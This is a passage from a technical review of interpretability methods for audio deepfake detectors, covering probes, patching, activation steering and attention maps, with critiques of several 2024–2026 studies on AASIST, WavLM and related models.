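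Planted cues also tend to be more local than real artefacts. The smoothing and phase alterations, which affect whole clips, carried over to real attacks much better than the energy and tone alterations, which have a definite location. The attacks and input features also differ, so locality may not be the reason. Still, the cues that are most convenient for scoring a map were among those least like real artefacts. A method that finds one weakened passage may miss slight errors in every vowel.

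Even when the cue is known, there may be no single correct region for a map to highlight. A network can derive the length of the leading silence from the silent frames, when speech begins, or how much of the input remains for speech. A map that highlights only the first word could therefore be accurate even if the detector relies on the length of the silence.

Training on a planted cue also produces a new detector. If its map passes the test, the method works for that network and that cue, but the detector in a published figure may combine dozens of weak cues in ways the method handles badly. Weakening the planted cue in steps would bring the test closer to that case. The experimenter could record the strengths at which the detector stops responding to the cue and the map stops highlighting it. If the map stops highlighting the cue while the detector still relies on it, the map would probably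 also miss real artefacts of similar strength.

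## Probing and altering a detector's internal activations

Masks and planted cues change the sound that a detector receives. Researchers can also leave the sound alone and work on the activations, either by testing what information a layer contains or by changing its values while the detector runs. These experiments answer three separate questions:

- Do a layer's activations contain enough information to predict some property of the clip, such as the speaker's gender?
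- Does the verdict depend on that layer?
- Does the verdict depend on one particular direction within the layer, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across its activations?

A yes to one of them doesn't imply a yes to the next.

### Three experiments and their controls

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. Its success shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the detector uses it. In the six-cell detector, a probe could predict loudness perfectly from channel 1, but that channel supplies only 0.1 of the score of 1.1, and the verdict would be the same without it. The usual control is a second probe trained on shuffled labels, which shows how well a probe can do when the labels are unrelated to the activations. The test clips also need different speakers from the training clips, because a gender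 probe could otherwise succeed by recognising individual voices.

Researchers alter a detector's internal activations by ablation, which sets some of them to zero, or by patching, which replaces them with activations from another clip. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) distinguishes two patching tests, one for sufficiency and one for necessity. Applied to a deepfake detector, the sufficiency test inserts activations from a fake clip while the detector processes a real one, and checks whether the verdict becomes spoof. The necessity test inserts activations from a real clip while the detector processes a fake one, and checks whether the spoof verdict disappears. Patching is informative only if the rest of the network also receives information that was not replaced. If all later layers depend on one layer alone, replacing that whole layer gives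 the other clip's score.

Patched activations can also change a verdict simply because they come from a different input. *Watching the Wrong Thing* (Gavin_Lee, 2026), an audit of two detectors, therefore compares patching with inserting random numbers that have the same mean and standard deviation as the patched activations.

The third experiment shifts the activations z along a direction v:

z′ = z + αv,

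where α sets the size of the step. The control is a step of the same length in a random direction. Without it, a changed verdict may only mean that the step was large.

### What probes can read

Liu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speaker and Spoof Embeddings via Probing*, trained probes on the 160 numbers from which AASIST computes its output. The probes identified the attack well and the speaker's gender moderately well, but did poorly on accent and age. Among the acoustic properties, they predicted average pitch best.

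AASIST's scores, however, had much the same distribution for men and women, so the detector seems to encode gender without favouring either. It may ignore gender when scoring, or it might use gender to correct for the higher pitch of most women's voices, which would also make the scores more alike. Liu, Yamagishi and colleagues prefer the second explanation. They found that the distances between real and fake clips differed less by gender in the final embedding than at the encoder's output. But they used a spectral distance at the encoder and cosine similarity at the embedding, so the change of measure may explain some of the convergence. A more direct test would be to shift the embedding along the gender direction and record the scores.

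In *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026) used the smaller version of WavLM without training it further on fakes. For each clip, they computed the means and standard deviations over time of each of the 13 layer outputs, which gave 1,536 numbers per layer. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer's numbers to separate real from fake speech in ASVspoof 5.

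The EER fell with depth to 6.07% at layer 11 and rose to 7.3% at layer 12. The pattern varied by attack. A12, which joins short pieces of real recordings, had an EER of up to about 80% in early layers and about 5% in late ones. Three speech synthesisers had lower EERs in the middle layers than in the late ones, where they exceeded 30%. The EER for attacks with adversarial filters, which aim to deceive detectors or speaker-recognition systems, stayed above 20% at every layer. Mallat and colleagues first took this as confirmation that the filters remove detectable artefacts. In a shorter version for the Odyssey 2026 workshop, they are more careful and add that the filters' noise may instead mislead detectors it wasn't designed for.

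They also trained a classifier on each of the 8,191 possible combinations of layers and chose among them on the development set. The best combination, layers 7 and 9 to 12, had an EER of 6.1% on the evaluation set, compared with 8.08% for all thirteen layers. Layer 11 alone did as well as those five. Using all thirteen gives the classifier 19,968 inputs, which makes it easier to overfit the training data. The result is useful for building a detector, but it doesn't show that the five layers contribute different kinds of evidence.

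Mallat and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to investigate what the layers represent. This method finds the weighted combination of a layer's activations that correlates most strongly with given measurements. They compared each layer with 17 acoustic measurements, three of which describe voice quality: jitter (irregularity in the length of successive vocal-fold cycles), shimmer (irregularity in their strength) and the harmonics-to-noise ratio.

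| Measurement | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral centroid | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Mean pitch | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Jitter | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Shimmer | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Mallat and colleagues conclude that growing sensitivity to voice quality drives the improvement in late layers. This is plausible, since vocoders are known to distort voice quality, but anything else that increases with depth would fit the error rates equally well. Voice quality also has its highest correlation at layer 12, where detection gets worse. They attribute the worse detection to a loss of spectral information, yet spectral information had already been declining since layer 7 while detection was improving. Removing the directions that predict jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise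 ratio from layer 11, then measuring the EER again, would show whether the classifier depends on them.

### How far other factors overlap with the real–fake contrast

In *Evidence Subspace Projection*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much of a detection decision a factor such as silence explains. They studied two pretrained speech models, XLS-R and HuBERT.

For each frame of audio, Xiao and colleagues marked the 1% of neurons with the highest activations. They also sorted the frames into fine-grained types of sound. For each group of recordings, they calculated the share of sound types to which each neuron responded more often than chance. The shares for all neurons form one vector per group. Subtracting the vector for bona fide speech from the vector for fakes gives a contrast r, which they call the decision axis. They calculated other contrasts in the same way, such as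 between silent and non-silent frames and between male and female speakers.

The overlap between r and a factor is

E = ‖Qᵀr̂‖²,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the factor's contrasts. For a factor with two groups, E is the squared cosine of the angle between the two contrasts. Factors with many groups would get higher values automatically, so Xiao and colleagues divide E by the effective number of independent directions.

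The table shows the percentage overlap with silence at the start and end of clips for XLS-R. The last column is for a version trained further on a large collection of deepfakes.

| Test data | No training on fakes | Trained on ASVspoof 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | Large deepfake collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 14.1 | 30.0 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 2.2 | 12.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
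| In-the-Wild | 0.3 | 9.9 | 1.5 | about 1 |

These results agree with the earlier evidence that silence is a shortcut in ASVspoof 2019. For In-the-Wild, silence was almost unrelated to the real–fake contrast until the model was trained on ASVspoof 2019, so training seems to have linked the two inside the network. The effect was much weaker for ASVspoof 5, whose recordings are more varied.

The word "decision" is misleading, though, because Xiao and colleagues compute r from the correct labels rather than from a detector's verdicts, and a model that wasn't trained on fakes gives no verdicts. An overlap of 30% means that the neurons that respond differently to real and fake speech also, to that extent, respond differently to silence and speech, not that silence decides 30% of cases. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap may come from another factor that correlates with silence.

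For gender, the overlap was at most 1.4% before training on fakes. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *SNAP* that speaker information strongly influences such models' representations. Their method estimates the directions that vary with the speaker and removes them before classification. The two findings are compatible because gender is only one part of a speaker's identity, and a representation can vary greatly between speakers in directions unrelated to whether the speech is fake.

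Attack type had the largest overlap on ASVspoof 5, at 19.2% for XLS-R and 29.6% for HuBERT. Xiao and colleagues regard this as a weakness because it suggests that some fakes resemble real speech more than others do. As support, they compare the two models after training and find that the one with less overlap had the lower EER in 18 of 22 comparisons. However, XLS-R had the lower EER in all 22, so the 18 are just the comparisons in which it also had less overlap. This doesn't show that overlap predicts errors across models in general.

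### Branches of AASIST3

In *Interpreting Multi-Branch Anti-Spoofing Architectures*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) study which parts of a detector handle which attacks. Their detector, AASIST3, has four parallel branches and two attention modules. For each clip, they summarised how the activations varied at 14 places in the network by taking the ten largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix at each place. They trained a second classifier, built from decision trees, to identify the attack from these 140 numbers. They then used SHAP to estimate how much each branch and module contributed to the second classifier's output.

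On this basis they describe four strategies. They say that AASIST3 successfully relies on a specialised branch for attack A09, where its EER is 0.05%, but confidently relies on the wrong branch for A18, where its EER is 28.6%.

However, the SHAP values explain the second classifier, which is trained to tell attacks apart. A large share for branch B1 on A18 means that B1's activations help distinguish A18 from other attacks. AASIST3 may still make little use of those activations, in which case the problem would be too little reliance on B1 rather than too much. The shares are also fairly even, since an equal division among six components would give each 16.7%, and the largest share was 24.2% for A18 and 22.9% for A09. The paper is also inconsistent about A18. Its main results name B1 as the dominant branch, but its comparison of scoring formulas names B0 under the formula used for those results.

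Viakhirev and colleagues state that their method finds correlations but doesn't establish causes. To test the account of A18, they could switch off B1 and see whether AASIST3 then recognises more A18 clips.

### A stable attention map that failed a test

In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) switches off parts of MOSAIC, a detector that handles both synthetic and replayed speech. MOSAIC combines layers 6 to 18 of the large version of WavLM with 152 handcrafted measurements of the vocal folds, the phase, the spectrum and the energy in different frequency bands.

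MOSAIC divides the measurements into six groups and uses each group to compute attention weights over the thirteen layers. The weights form a 6-by-13 map, with groups of measurements on one axis and layers on the other. Leaving aside that MOSAIC does this in four parallel heads, the output for group g is

O(g) = Σ_ℓ A(g, ℓ) · v(ℓ),

where A(g, ℓ) is the attention weight and v(ℓ) is a vector computed from layer ℓ of WavLM. MOSAIC averages the six outputs, places the result next to a plain average of the thirteen layers, and classifies the clip from both.

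Won began by setting the attention output to zero, without retraining, which left only the plain average. The table gives the EERs in per cent, with 95% intervals from resampling the test clips.

| Speech | Complete detector | Attention output removed | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic or converted | 2.19 | 1.52 | −0.67 | −0.83 to −0.39 |
| Replayed | 2.00 | 2.76 | +0.76 | +0.53 to +1.07 |

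The attention branch improved detection of replayed speech but worsened detection of synthetic speech, especially for the most difficult attacks. Without the branch, the EER fell from 8.95% to 6.30% for A10 and from 3.20% to 2.10% for A11. Only one of the thirteen attacks, A19, became harder to detect.

Won concludes that the handcrafted measurements supply evidence of replay that WavLM lacks, but the formula doesn't support this so directly. Each v(ℓ) comes from WavLM and the measurements only determine the weights, so removing the output also removes a second summary of WavLM's layers. Won could separate the two effects by patching another clip's handcrafted measurements into MOSAIC and leaving the WavLM layers unchanged. Any change in the EER would then come from the measurements.

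The attention map was very stable. Won computed the average map 200 times, each time from a different random sample of test clips. The mean rank correlation between the maps was 0.993, and the same cell had the highest value every time. Attention concentrated on layers 6 to 8.

Won then tested whether the map also shows which layers matter by removing one WavLM layer at a time from the attention branch and recording the increase in EER. If the map is faithful, removing a layer with a high weight should raise the error more than removing one with a low weight. The rank correlation between weight and EER increase was +0.62 (p = 0.03) for replayed speech but −0.28 (p = 0.35) for synthetic speech, where a high weight did not indicate that the detector needed the layer.

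A map can therefore be stable without being faithful. Resampling the clips only shows that the average weights are precise, and a fixed network will nearly always give a precise average over thousands of clips, whatever its later layers do with the values that the weights select. Showing that a feature map looks the same across many clips likewise establishes little about its effect on the verdict.

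The test is weaker evidence about this detector. With thirteen layers, the 95% intervals run from roughly −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech and from 0.1 to 0.9 for replay. Neighbouring layers of WavLM contain similar information, so when one layer is removed, the others may compensate. Won therefore says that removing single layers may be too crude to settle the result on synthetic speech, and suggests removing blocks of neighbouring layers. The experiments also cover only one trained network and 2,000 real recordings for each kind of attack.

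The EER is also a poor measure of a layer's influence, as it was for masked frequency bands. The attention branch made the detector worse on synthetic speech, so removing its most influential layers might lower the EER. Even a map that ranked the layers perfectly by influence would then correlate negatively with the increase in EER. The average change in the clips' scores would be a better measure.

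### An accurate probe that points the wrong way

*Watching the Wrong Thing*, an audit by Gavin_Lee, compares directions within a layer. It was posted as a project report on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. It covers only two models, the original AASIST and SSL-AASIST, which uses XLS-R as its front end.

In the experiment on clean audio, Gavin_Lee averaged the output of AASIST's spectral attention layer separately for fake and real clips, then subtracted the real average from the fake one. Adding this difference to the activations of real clips lowered the probability of bona fide speech from 0.997 to 0.015, and subtracting it from the activations of fake clips raised the probability from 0.107 to 0.885.

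A linear probe on the same layer classified 98.8% of held-out clips correctly. The probe's output rises fastest in the direction given by its weights. A step in that direction left the detector's probability of bona fide speech at 0.997, about the same as a step in a random direction (0.999). An equal step along the difference of averages reduced that probability to 0.033.

A small example shows how an accurate probe can point in a useless direction. Suppose a layer has two activations:

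x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n,

where s is 1 for fakes and −1 for real speech, and n is noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The detector adds the two and calls the clip fake if the sum, s + 2n, is above zero. It is right about 99.4% of the time. The best probe subtracts them instead, because x₁ − x₂ = s and the noise cancels. It is always right. But moving along the probe's direction, (1, −1), raises one activation and lowers the other by the same amount, so the detector's sum doesn't change. The difference of averages is (2, 0), and adding it to a real clip raises the sum by 2, which nearly always changes the verdict.

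More generally, the weights of such a probe are approximately

w ≈ Σ⁻¹(μ_spoof − μ_bona fide),

where the μ are the class averages and Σ is the covariance of the activations. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of noisy directions, which improves the probe but can turn it away from what the detector uses. The angle between the two directions is no reliable warning. In the example their cosine is 0.71, although one direction has no effect. In AASIST it was 0.39, far above the average of 0.09 for random directions.

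Gavin_Lee repeated the experiment for other layers and for SSL-AASIST. The table gives the step size at which the detector's classification changed, so a smaller number means a stronger effect.

| Model and layer | Test | Difference of averages | Probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, spectral attention | sufficiency | 2.12 | never | never |
| AASIST, temporal attention | sufficiency | 1.05 | 2.66 | never |
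| AASIST, final embedding | sufficiency | 0.68 | 1.31 | never |
| SSL-AASIST, temporal attention | sufficiency | 1.26 | 2.29 | never |
| SSL-AASIST, temporal attention | necessity | 0.80 | never | never |
| SSL-AASIST, spectral attention | not specified | never | never | never |

Gavin_Lee counts six valid cases, excluding the final embedding of SSL-AASIST because random steps also changed the verdict there. The probe's direction had no effect in two of the six. In three others it changed the verdict, but needed a step about twice as large as the difference of averages did, or larger. In the remaining case no direction changed the verdict, so the claim that the difference of averages beat the probe in every valid case holds for only five of the six.

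The weaker result is still useful because it shows that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that its weights describe the detector's own computation. As Gavin_Lee notes, this isn't new, since Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that differences of averages had more effect than probe directions in language models.

### From activations back to sound

Even a direction that reliably changes the verdict doesn't identify which property of the audio the detector is responding to. The difference between the average activations for fake and real speech includes the effects of everything that differs between the two sets of clips. If the fakes have shorter silences, it includes the effect of those silences along with that of any artefacts. Adding this difference to a real clip's activations may therefore change the verdict through a shortcut such as silence length.

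A probe tests only for the properties that the researcher chose to label. It may predict jitter from a layer's activations by using some other property of the voice that correlates with jitter. The position of an activation also does not identify the sound that produced it, because WavLM and similar models mix information from the whole clip into every time step.

Making a detector's activations simpler only partly helps to identify what it detects. In *Sparse Deepfake Detection Promotes Better Disentanglement*, Teissier, Tahon and colleagues (2025) changed AASIST to keep only the few largest values in its last hidden layer and set the rest to zero. With 20 of 320 values kept, the EER on ASVspoof 5 was 23.36%, compared with 28.94% for the original design. One dimension carried information about a single attack, A13. This links the dimension to a speech synthesiser but doesn't show which property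 of the speech it responds to, which could be a tone, a rhythm or a typical voice. Teissier and colleagues selected this dimension as an example and left finer properties of the sound to future work.

*Why Fake?* (2026) adds and removes named visual concepts inside an image deepfake detector and checks whether the classification changes. Staněk and colleagues, who studied speech, could name the cues only after listening to the highlighted passages.

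A researcher who already suspects that a detector responds to a particular sound can build the direction from that sound. Negroni and colleagues' altered recordings would suit this because each differs from its original in one known way. The average difference in activations between the altered clips and their originals gives a direction for, say, a weakened passage. If shifting other clips' activations along this direction changes their scores as weakening a passage in the audio does, the detector probably responds to the weakening. The direction would still include side effects of the edit, such as the abrupt edges of the weakened passage, so the comparison also needs clips with the same edges but no loss of energy between them.
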